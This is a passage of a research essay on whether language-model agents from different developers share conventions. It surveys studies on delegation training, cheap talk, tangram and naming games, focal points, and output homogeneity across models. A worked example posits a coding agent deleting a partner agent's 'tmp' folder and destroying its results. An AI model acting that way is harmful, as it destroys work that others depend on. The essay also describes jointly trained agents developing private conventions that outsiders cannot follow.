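Self-play caused the original problem in the lever game, and developers now use a form of it after pretraining. A model can handle a long task faster by splitting it among subagents, so developers train models to do this well. In *General learned delegation by clones*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to start copies of itself, give each a part of the problem and combine their answers. The main agent and its copies shared one set of weights and one reward, which was based on whether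 the final answer was right and reduced if they wrote too much. The trained model solved more arithmetic problems than the original and generated 930 tokens on average, compared with 1,924.

Private conventions can develop, as in the lever game, because any way of dividing the work that both sides understand earns the full reward. Two features of the training make them more likely. A copy could return at most 256 bytes, about two short sentences, which favours abbreviations. Training also ignored the work of any copy whose answer the software could not parse, so the model had to learn that software's format. The reward did not depend on whether another company's model could have understood the messages.

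Unlike the lever-pulling agents, Qwen began with ordinary language, and its training penalised drifting from the starting model. A language model has a strong initial tendency to request the second term by writing "compute the second term", which any partner would understand. Private conventions seem more likely in details that ordinary language leaves open, such as how much of a problem to hand over or what to leave out of a report.

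Commercial developers train agents to work together on a larger scale. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) introduced Agent Swarm, in which the model splits a complex task into parts and runs them at the same time. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot trained the model to direct up to 100 subagents, first keeping the subagents fixed and later training them together with the main model. Moonshot has not published the full method, so outsiders cannot easily judge what habits it produces. Academic work is moving the same way. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, 2026) teaches agents when and how to delegate and communicate, and *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent and its subagents jointly on research tasks.

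The clearest evidence that joint training can damage compatibility still comes from agents that are not language models. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) used a standard method called MAPPO to train teams in a cramped kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked. The agents averaged 18.5 points with their own team and 3.0 with ten unfamiliar partners. Before the joint training, they had scored about 9.8 points more with those same unfamiliar partners, so the training had made them worse with strangers. Agents trained with another learning rule, Disco103, averaged only 2.8 with their own team but 10.0 with the unfamiliar partners, so the damage depends heavily on the training method.

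Self-play does not always have this effect. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), five driving agents, each trained in a separate self-play run, drove about as successfully with one another as with their own copies when moved from Boston to Singapore. This shows that separate training runs can reach compatible behaviour, although all five agents used the same method, which makes this an easier test than pairing agents from different companies.

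Developers can also train a model to work with other companies' models. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a model to direct language models from several providers by choosing which ones should communicate and writing their instructions. The directing model's reward depends on what the other models do with its instructions, so it has to write instructions they can follow.

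## The case that agents can talk or adapt instead

A third view holds that the conventions agents bring with them hardly matter, because capable agents can settle on new ones when they meet. An agent that saves a project's instructions under an unusual name can tell its partner the name. If it doesn't, the partner can work out how the first agent names things from the other files. On this view, agents need only a common language and the general ability to use it from pretraining.

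### Why one announcement is enough in theory

Economists call messages cheap talk when they have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain why people can still believe such messages. They imagine two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together. Their town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one by the railway station. Meeting at any of the good ones is worth 3 to each, and meeting at the station restaurant is worth 1 to each. If they go to different places, each gets 0, except that anyone alone at the station restaurant loses 2.

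Suppose Susan says she is going to the second restaurant. Roberto can believe her, because misleading him would only leave her eating alone. His best choice is then to go there too, and once she expects him there, she has no reason to go elsewhere. They meet, and each gets 3.

Without talking, they would do much worse. If each picked one of the three good restaurants at random, they would meet a third of the time and get 1 on average. If both went to the station because it stands out, they would get 1 for certain. Players in the lever game also do better by talking than by relying on the focal point, because they can announce one of the 1.0 levers instead of settling for the 0.9 lever.

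The argument depends on the players wanting the same thing. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that cheap talk cannot coordinate players completely if their interests conflict even slightly. Agents with identical goals avoid this problem but still need a common language. The logic of the game allows Roberto to treat Susan's words as noise, or to take "the second restaurant" to mean the third. Farrell and Rabin assume that players take words in their usual sense. Language models learn that usual sense from human text, so this argument also relies on shared pretraining.

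The players also need a way to decide who leads. If Susan and Roberto name different restaurants at the same moment, each may switch to the other's choice, which leaves them no better off. Farrell and Rabin call this a "sidewalk shuffle", like two pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Players with identical interests will get out of it if they can talk for long enough. A rule such as "the first to speak decides" would end it at once, but that rule is a convention that both have to know.

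### Situations that talk does not cover

Hammond and colleagues expect failures between agents with the same goal to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, though they think such failures may still be a risk in the near term. They make exceptions for cases where agents lack the time or resources to talk, or where a message would reveal information an agent has to keep private.

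Agents must also notice that there is something to agree on, which Hammond and colleagues warn may not be obvious in unfamiliar situations. For example, an agent may name an instructions file without treating the name as a decision, and so not mention it. Its partner looks for a README, finds none and concludes that there are no instructions. Either agent could have explained itself if the other had asked. But programming involves many choices this small, and discussing them all would leave agents little time for other work. Better reasoning should help an agent identify which choices to discuss, but for the rest it still depends on sharing habits with its partner.

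### One word between different models

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested how much a minimal message helps models from different developers cooperate. Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 played a game in which each chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, the stag hunters got nothing and the hare hunters got 3 each. Hunting the stag has the higher expected score only if the chance that the other three all join in is above 30%, or about 67% for each of them.

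Without messages, the models never hunted the stag. When each could first broadcast one word of its choice, they hunted it 96.7% of the time. Groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family, went from 52.2% to 100%. So models from different developers can use and trust each other's words, at least in a simple case. But these players already knew which outcome was best, and lacked only confidence that the others would choose it. In the lever game the best options are all equally good, so four agents speaking at once could name four different levers.

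Talking did not always help agents whose interests conflicted. In another of Madmoun and Lahlou's games, four agents could pay tokens into a common pot, and each token returned only 0.4 to the agent that paid it in. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens because other agents exploited and punished those that had signalled cooperation. When the researchers increased the return to a full token, so that agents lost nothing by contributing, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%.

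### Learning how a partner describes things

Partners who meet repeatedly can also develop conventions without discussing them. Psychologists study this with tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. One player describes a figure and the other has to pick it out. Over several rounds, pairs typically settle on short names for the figures, such as "the ice skater".

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used this game to compare pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 agents, and people paired with GPT-5. Partners saw the same ten figures and played 50 rounds, taking turns describing and choosing. Each figure came up once in every ten rounds. After each round, both players saw the intended figure and the chosen one. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a person or an AI.

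| Pair | Accuracy in the first ten rounds | Accuracy at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

Two copies of GPT-5 share all their training, but at first they misunderstood each other almost half the time. They then improved faster than people did, reaching 86% accuracy in the second set of ten rounds. Their descriptions stayed long and relied heavily on geometry. Only 5% were plain comparisons like "the ice skater", versus 68% in human pairs.

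People and GPT-5 improved much less together. One possible reason is that GPT-5 did not learn from its successes with human partners. In every other pairing, players reused more of a description's words if it had worked the last time, but GPT-5 showed no significant tendency to do this when describing figures to a person.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and it now reused successful descriptions. Partners took it for a person 59% of the time, up from 12%. Its accuracy with people rose slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions were accurate and brief, although the researchers had refined the instructions using games between such copies.

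These results count against the claim that learning from human text makes a model compatible with people. GPT-5 was trained on a vast amount of human writing and could imitate human style on request, but it still worked better with a copy of itself. Jones and colleagues suggest that the copies did well because their shared architecture, training data and prompt gave them the same biases in interpreting descriptions. If so, partners need something in common before they can adapt to each other, and adapting cannot fully replace it.

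Pretraining may have helped less here because human writing contains much less about how to describe an abstract figure than about what to call an instructions file. Jones and colleagues also did not pair GPT-5 with another company's model. Such a pair might do as badly as a person with GPT-5 or, if models share biases that people lack, almost as well as two copies of GPT-5.

Other experiments found that AI pairs did not adapt even to each other. Jones and colleagues cite work by Zeng and others in which AI pairs became less accurate over repeated rounds of describing pictures of baskets, in a version of the task where one partner gave all the descriptions. *TRACE* (2026) describes an earlier tangram experiment in which human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while AI pairs formed no comparable conventions. Four of the five models tested were older than GPT-5 and the fifth was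 its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, so weaker abilities may explain part of the difference. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that agents can succeed in these games without forming conventions specific to one partner.

### Training models to form conventions

Developers can also train models to adapt in this way. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, found places in 2,000 television scripts where a speaker mentioned something again in fewer words. They then trained two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer the full phrase at first mention and the shorter one later.

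The test was a different task, in which a model had to describe one of four everyday objects without naming it, and each object came up six times. Before training, both models failed to settle on short descriptions, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and their descriptions often grew longer. Afterwards, Gemma's descriptions shrank by 26% over the game and Llama's by 14%, while the listener became more accurate at identifying the objects. People still did better, getting down to about 17 characters per description, compared with 31 for Gemma and 42 for Llama.

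The listener was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so these pairs mixed different models, but the listener never had to describe anything. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) instead trained a model based on Gemma 3 12B both to be understood and to keep its messages short. Jones and colleagues report that conventions then emerged with human listeners. The choice of listener in training probably matters a great deal, since a model that practices only with copies of itself can develop conventions that others don't share.

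### Groups that settle on a common name

The naming game tests whether a group can arrive at a convention when its members meet only in pairs. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents. In each encounter, two agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its own last five encounters, but its instructions did not mention a group. With three of the four models tested, groups agreed on a single letter by about round 15, while groups using the fourth, Llama 2, took longer. If a round is 24 encounters, as in the researchers' later work, each agent had taken part in about 30 encounters by round 15.

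Every group consisted of copies of one model, and the researchers left mixed groups to future work. The letters that groups tended to settle on also differed between models.

In their version with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent that failed to match nearly always switched to its partner's letter. Their measurements imply that if the same two agents met again straight away, both would usually switch, and they would match only about 5% of the time. At a third meeting they would match about 53% of the time, because both would then lean towards M.

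In a later paper by the same research team, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how four models chose between two words after every possible recent history, then used these measurements to simulate groups of different sizes. Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. Offered "White" and "African", GPT-4o agents settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000.

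Each of these groups also consisted of a single model, and groups of different models could reliably reach opposite results. When the options were "her" and "his", Qwen groups and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o groups and Llama groups settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had started with nearly the same preferences. So if each company's agents adapt mainly to one another, adaptation could make the companies' conventions diverge even where pretraining had given them a common start.

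When agents have no preference among possible labels, the one they agree on depends on chance. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes groups of 24 GPT-4o agents that agreed on one of three labels without any reward for doing so. Two groups of agents running the same model can therefore end up with different conventions.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, ran the game with mixed groups. Each group had eight agents from each of three models, and each model's agents began with a memory full of their own meaningless label. In all seven model families tested, such as Claude Opus 5 with Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, the group most often adopted the strongest model's label. Minegishi and colleagues think this is because stronger models more consistently repeat whichever label is most common in their memory, so the other agents hear it more often.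 They describe the share x of each label k by

rate of change of x(k) = x(k) × [w(k) × x(k) − the sum of w × x² over all labels]

where w(k) measures how strongly the model that started with label k pulls the group towards it. For the three sizes of Gemma 4, w is 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a third of the group, the largest model's label at first gains about 4 percentage points per 20 rounds and the smallest model's loses about 6. The lead then feeds on itself, and the largest model's label won 78% of the trials.

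Only one of these tests mixed models from different developers. It grouped Google's Gemma 4 31B with two Alibaba models of similar size, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the trials, not far from a third each. *KoAGE* (2026) also used mixed groups, which invented Korean names for new things. Groups combining four models formed a shared name in 31 of 32 sessions, though a session counted if just two agents reported the same name. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of the 31 names. Models from different developers can therefore form a convention together, at least when they have many exchanges.

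### What adaptation needs

Agents can adapt only through repeated contact. The copies of GPT-5 had to describe each figure about four times before they almost always understood each other. In the experiments by Minegishi and colleagues, increasing the group from 3 agents to 24 raised the total number of interactions needed to reach agreement 14- to 19-fold, though each agent spoke only about twice as many times. Longer memories slowed agreement, probably because the group took longer to replace the labels its members started with.

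They also need feedback. In the tangram game and in Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game, agents learned at once whether they had succeeded and what their partner had chosen. In an experiment with people, *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* found that seeing a partner's previous action improved coordination, as cheap talk did, though neither worked perfectly. A coding agent may get no such signal. If its partner never finds the instructions, the error may appear much later, with nothing to show that a file name caused it. Hammond and colleagues note that when several agents act in a complex setting, it can be hard to tell whose action caused a failure.

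Finally, agents need time to adapt and a record of what they have learned. The models in the tangram and naming games adapted by reading the earlier rounds in their prompts, not by further training. If a scaffold discards that record when a job ends, the agents have to start again the next time they meet. Even a saved record may be of little use with a different partner. Two self-driving cars making way for an ambulance usually have no history together and get only one attempt, so each has to rely on its existing habits.

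## What sharing a culture does for human coordination

Two strangers both pull over to the right for an ambulance because they learned to drive under the same rules. People from one culture can often coordinate like this without talking, and the optimistic view of language-model agents is that models trained on that culture's writing should therefore manage it too. This follows only if people succeed because of something that models also have.

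### Picking an option and trying to match

Two people might name the same flower because both like roses, or because each has thought about what the other will say. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) separated these possibilities in *The Nature of Salience* by comparing people who just picked an option with people who tried to match a partner. An option has primary salience if many people pick it without thinking, and secondary salience if people choose it because they expect others to pick it.

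Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, used this approach to test two explanations of how people find focal points. On the first, called cognitive hierarchy theory, people guess what others would pick without thinking and respond to that. On the second, called team reasoning, each person looks for a rule that would serve both players if both followed it, such as "choose the odd one out". The researchers put one set of 14 questions to people in Amsterdam and another to people in Nottingham. (Aharon and colleagues later gave both sets to language models.)

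The Amsterdam experiment supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) compares one question from each experiment, both offering four capitals and one lesser-known town. In Amsterdam, where the options were Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, only 17% of people guessed that a partner had picked Mannheim, but 44% chose it when trying to match. In Nottingham, where the options were Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, 51% guessed that a partner had picked Paris, and 61% chose it when trying to match.

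Each method worked fairly well within its own group, but a player who looks for the odd one out will choose Calais and fail to match anyone who chooses Paris. Partners therefore need to approach the problem in the same way, as well as know the same facts about cities. The two groups answered different questions and Paris was an unusually strong favourite, so the contrast may have little to do with nationality, and the results can't show how well a Dutch player and an English player would have done together.

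Bardsley and colleagues took these results as a sign of skill, because most people in each place used the same method. Gneezy and Rottenstreich are more skeptical. They gave students at one American university three options, two US presidents and a Chinese city, and paid them $5 if they chose the same one as a partner from the same session. Everyone first shuffled cards showing the options, so nobody could rely on their order. Some other students simply picked an option, and others earned $5 if they agreed with a partner on which option was different from the rest.

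| Options | Picked the city freely | Chose the city to match a partner | Named the city as the different one | Chance that two people trying to match did so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 48% | 64% | 87% | 47% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 71% | 74% | 94% | 58% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 27% | 22% | 80% | 34% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 40% | 38% | 92% | 33% |

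When the options were two obscure presidents and Tianjin, students who were trying to match did so more often than the 36% expected from students who merely picked. When the options were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, they matched only as often as chance, although 92% could see that Shanghai was the different one. Presumably they did not use that difference to coordinate because a partner might well have chosen Lincoln or Washington. Their shared culture made coordination harder here because it made all three options stand out. Language models are trained on text about many famous things and could easily have the same difficulty.

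The lever game has a similar obstacle, because the one lever players can single out has a lower payoff than the others. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, tested people on games with three ways to coordinate, two of which were interchangeable. People were less likely to reason as a team when the unique solution was worse than the other two, and more likely to do so when it gave the players more equal payoffs. So in games like the lever game, people are less likely to use the reasoning that would lead two strangers to the 0.9 lever.

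### Small differences in payoff

In the games with presidents and cities, a match was worth the same to both players. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested what happens when it is worth slightly more to one of them. Instructions reproduced in the *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"* asked people to imagine playing with a University of Chicago student. Each player could go to either the Sears Tower, then world famous, or the little-known AT&T Building across the street.

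*Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking* (Crawford, 2008) reports that when a match at either the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building was worth 100 to both players, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two players would have met 82% of the time. When a match at the Sears Tower was instead worth 100 to one player and 101 to the other, with these amounts reversed for the AT&T Building, only about 60% chose the Sears Tower, and the chance of meeting fell to 52%, barely better than a coin toss.

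These players earned nothing, but the effect was at least as strong when players could win real money. The paid players chose between the labels X and Y, and X stood out more. In the unequal games, a match on X paid player 2 more and a match on Y paid player 1 more.

| Payoffs for a match | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
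| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

When the payoffs differed by ten cents, the players matched less often than if they had chosen at random. Most people chose the label their partner preferred, apparently out of politeness, and so failed to match. When the difference was a dollar or more, most people chose the label they preferred themselves and again failed to match.

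Crawford explains this without assuming that players are being polite. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to follow instinct and choose X, the label that pays player 2 more, with a probability p slightly above one half. Player 1 then expects to earn $5 × p from X and $5.10 × (1 − p) from Y. If p is 0.52, X is worth $2.60 and Y about $2.45, so player 1 chooses X. If Y pays $6, it is worth $2.88 and player 1 chooses Y. Player 2 reasons the same way and chooses the opposite label. If 70% of people reason like this and the other 30% think one step further, the predicted choices are within ten percentage points of the actual ones in all the unequal games. But the explanation requires p to lie between 0.505 and 0.545, a narrow range that the researchers estimated from the results.

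Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, found that when both players had the same payoffs, raising the stakes made them more likely to match on the label that stood out. When the payoffs were unequal, the size of the stakes made no difference.

Agents with identical goals avoid this trap, but agents that work for different companies may have goals that are only nearly identical. If each company pays for its own agent's computing, for example, both companies will want the job done, but each will slightly prefer that the other's agent do more of the work.

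### Groups with their own shorthand

A common culture also doesn't stop small groups from developing habits that outsiders cannot follow. In an experiment with students at Caltech and Carnegie Mellon, Weber and Camerer showed how quickly this happens (*Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, 2003). Two students had the same 16 photographs of offices. One, the manager, learned which eight to choose and in what order, and described them to the other, the employee. Both earned more the faster they finished. They played 20 rounds, swapping roles each time.

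One pair began by describing a photograph as three people looking at two computers that seemed to show PowerPoint charts, with details of their clothes and hair. After several rounds they said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same photograph "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". With such names, the average time per round fell from 249 to 48 seconds.

The researchers then merged pairs. A manager from one pair kept their old employee, gained one from another pair, and described the photographs to both at once for ten more rounds. The average time was 130 seconds in the first merged round and 111 seconds over the first five, compared with 52 seconds just before the merger. It rose in all 11 sessions. Groups that had three members from the start learned as fast as pairs, so the larger group size did not cause the slowdown.

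The merger also slowed the employee who already knew the shorthand. One pair of students called a photograph "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor who taught them both. The new employee had never heard of Rao, so the manager had to find another description while the old employee waited.

The merged groups recovered. They were much faster than beginners from the start, and they averaged 61 seconds in the last five rounds. Ordinary English was enough for them to rebuild a shorthand in a few rounds, which supports the view that agents can adapt. But their common background had not made their two original shorthands compatible. Copies of one model that train together on the same tasks are in a similar position to these pairs, and may have practised for far longer than 20 rounds.

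Before the merger, Weber and Camerer asked everyone, all of whom could see how fast both pairs had been, to predict the average time over the ten merged rounds, and paid them for accurate answers. The average prediction was 69 seconds and the actual average was 86. Of the 43 predictions, 33 were too optimistic. When the merged groups did badly, people tended to blame members of the other pair instead of the difference in how the two pairs spoke. A company makes the same sort of forecast when it predicts how well two agents will cooperate from how well each does with its own copies.

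### What people share besides text

People in one culture share more than text. The students who told Schelling they would meet at Grand Central's information booth had taken the train to the station and waited at the booth. Drivers have similar bodies and eyes and see the same road markings. A model learns about all of this from descriptions, which often leave out what their writers thought too obvious to mention.

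People also face correction when they break a convention. A driver on the wrong side of the road risks a crash or a fine. In Weber and Camerer's experiment, both players lost time when the employee did not immediately understand a name. Pretraining also corrects a model, but only for errors in predicting the next word of its training text. If two companies' models name files differently, nothing in pretraining brings their conventions closer together. Post-training could, if developers tested their models with those of other companies and rewarded them for using compatible conventions.

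However, two models may share far more text than any two people do. Each person has read only a tiny fraction of the web, and two people's reading may barely overlap. Uday Rao's students knew a name that other students at their own university did not. Two models trained on much of the same crawl may know the same obscure names, file layouts and abbreviations. In this respect, models have more in common than the comparison with people suggests, at least for conventions that people write down.

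But people usually know more than language-model agents do about what they share with a partner. Gneezy and Rottenstreich's students knew that their partner was in the same session. The Chicago instructions told people which university their imagined partner attended. Schelling's respondents could assume that a fellow student took the same trains. All of them could work out what would be obvious to their partner. A language-model agent may know only that its partner is another agent, and not which company's model the partner runs or what instructions it has. Even if the agent learns the model's name, it may know little about that model, because most of its own training text predates the model's release.

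### Having the same habit and knowing that it is shared

Two agents share a habit if they would choose the same option without thinking about each other. They can share a habit without either knowing that the other has it. The optimistic argument is mainly about habits, since two models could get the same preferences from pretraining without learning anything about each other.

Shared habits are enough for coordination when a mismatch does little harm. An agent that looks for a README will find it if its partner habitually writes one, whatever either believes about the other. If there is no README, the agent can look at the other files.

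A costly mismatch is different because holding back may be better than following the habit. Suppose that an agent treats any folder called "tmp" as disposable. It finds one that its partner created, and the disk is nearly full. If the partner has the same habit, deleting the folder gains 1. If the partner keeps its only copy of some results there, deleting it loses L. Leaving the folder alone gains and loses nothing. If q is the probability that the partner has the same habit, deleting is worthwhile on average only if

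q > L / (1 + L)

To delete the folder, the agent needs to be more than 50% sure that its partner shares the habit if L is 1, more than 90% sure if L is 9, and more than 99% sure if L is 99. If L is 9 and the agent is 80% sure, it should leave the folder alone, and the pair loses the benefit of the habit if they do share it. An agent that deletes the folder without considering its partner will be right if the habit is shared, but it will also delete the folder when the habit isn't shared, destroying its partner's results.

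When a mismatch would cause serious problems, agents need both a shared habit and good reason to believe it is shared. The probability they assign to its being shared must be accurate and high enough, but they don't need common knowledge in Lewis's sense.

The requirement is harder to meet when both agents have to act at once. Two drivers may both have learned to pull over to the right, but if one is unsure of the other and stops in place, the ambulance may still be stuck. Each driver needs to expect the other to trust the convention enough to follow it. The language models that did not hunt the stag until they could exchange one word lacked this confidence.

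People get much of this confidence from knowing where their partner comes from. Developers could give agents a substitute by telling them which model a partner is running and how often the two models have matched on similar choices.

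## Whether models from different developers give the same answers

An agent can be told how often its partner's model has matched its own only if somebody has measured how often the two models match. The closest large-scale evidence compares the answers different models give to the same question when each answers alone and isn't asked to match the others. If shared training text gives models common preferences, their answers should still agree.

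### Open-ended questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 questions from real chatbot conversations. The questions had no single right answer; one, for example, requested a metaphor about time. Each model answered each question 50 times. The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Unrelated texts have a similarity near 0, and identical texts have a similarity of 1.

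Jiang and colleagues found that answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". For each question, the researchers pooled the answers of 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. The 25 models' metaphors about time seemed to form just two groups, a large one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. The researchers did not establish the cause, but suggested shared data or training on AI-written text.

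Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the original study's only baseline was pairs of answers to different questions, whose similarity is about 0.11. Two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they look similar even when they express different ideas. They therefore reanalysed the original answers of 43 models, comparing answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers grouped answers by idea.

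Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of repetition, compared with 61.2% in the original study. Some of the sameness therefore remains under the stricter comparison. But the 61.2% is for pairs of answers from one model, so the remaining sameness is mainly evidence that models repeat themselves. The lowest average similarity between different models is about the same as for answers with different ideas. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. It would be one if the models' answers never overlapped, and about 22 if nobody could tell the models apart.

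Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. The river appeared in 90% of the original answers and weaving in only 3%, so one idea dominated instead of two. They then collected 750 answers from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including some from early 2026. Of the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85% used the river. Two of these answers drawn at random would both use it about 72% of the time. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so models would probably agree less on most others.

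People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may have learned a human habit, as the optimistic view predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody had collected human answers to the same questions. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares people with 23 open models (models that anyone can download) on 390 other questions in 13 languages, each with answers from about three people. In every language except Basque, which has the least text available, two different models gave more similar answers than two different people did.

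The three studies used the same embedding model, so their results fit on one scale, although they asked different questions.

| Pair of answers | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| To different questions | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| To the same question, by two people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| To the same question, with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
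| To the same question, by two models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| To the same question, by one model | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Different models are more alike than different people, but less alike than copies of one model. Some of the gap between models and people may come from the length of their answers. The models wrote about four times as much as the people did, and Davey and colleagues checked the effect of length only for answers from a single model.

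### Similar text and different choices

How similar two agents' texts are is a poor guide to whether the agents will act compatibly. Two coding agents might write almost identical plans for a program, except that one puts the helper functions in "utils" and the other looks for them in "helpers". An embedding model would give the plans a high similarity score, but the program would fail. Two other agents might describe their plans in quite different words and still use the same folder.

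Embeddings also miss differences that people notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, describe two answers with a similarity of 0.85 that people rated only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. The researchers compared 18 models on 25 measures, including meaning, wording and layout. To put the measures on one scale, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

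where D is the average distance between two answers: picked at random from all questions and models, from different models answering the same question, or from one model answering the same question twice. N is 1 if two models are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 if they are no more alike than random answers. For embeddings it is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) ≈ 0.91. A measure of shared wording gives 0.34, and the phrases with which models end their answers give only 0.10.

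Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. On most of the measures that changed significantly, each model became more consistent with itself and less like the others. This fits the sceptical view if training strengthened a preference for different answers in each model. The overall topic and gist of answers, as measured by embeddings, became 10% more alike between models, but the sentence-by-sentence distance between models grew by 9.6%. The models also differed in size and design, so post-training may not be the whole explanation.

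Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, examined which metaphors three models chose when they had only been pretrained. Each model completed a metaphor 100 times for each of five subjects, after a typical chatbot opening ("Sure! Happy to help."). The table gives each model's most common choice and how often the model made it.

| Subject | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
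|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Fortier and colleagues see some convergence even on hope, because a light, a candle and a lighthouse are related ideas. But agents that had to name the same thing would fail with these three answers. When the models are compared in pairs on each of the five subjects, their favourites match in 7 of 15 comparisons.

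Complete sharpening, which makes each model always give its most likely answer, would make some of these pairs match more often and others less often, as with the folder names. Llama and Qwen would both answer "shadow" for doubt about 19% of the time (0.51 × 0.37) without sharpening and every time with it. Llama and OLMo have different most likely answers for time, so sharpening would reduce their match rate from at most 24% to zero.

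### Before and after post-training

Researchers disagree about whether pretraining or post-training creates these favourites. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes them to post-training. In its test, a version of Qwen3 with only pretraining gave about 9.3 distinct answers in 10 attempts at a question, while the post-trained version gave about 3.6. Fortier and colleagues argue that post-training mostly brings out preferences the pretrained model already has. Their pretrained models gave varied metaphors when asked only to continue a sentence, but repeated a few favourites when given the chatbot opening or a few examples.

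Fortier and colleagues trained Llama further on about 1,000 examples. Thirty metaphors on unrelated subjects were enough to bring out clear favourites for most of the five subjects. Adding one example that used an existing favourite strengthened it, and the model then chose it in 48% to 92% of its answers. One example of an implausible metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect, but five to seven copies did. Commercial post-training uses far more data, so it could presumably change preferences that this experiment did not. Some of Llama's favourites did change after Meta's own post-training.

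For agents from different companies, whether two models narrow to the same answers matters more than when the narrowing happens. The study *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed two versions of OLMo 3 that went through the same kinds of post-training with different data. The two versions lost variety at different stages but kept similar amounts, 38% and 34% of the original model's variety in meaning.

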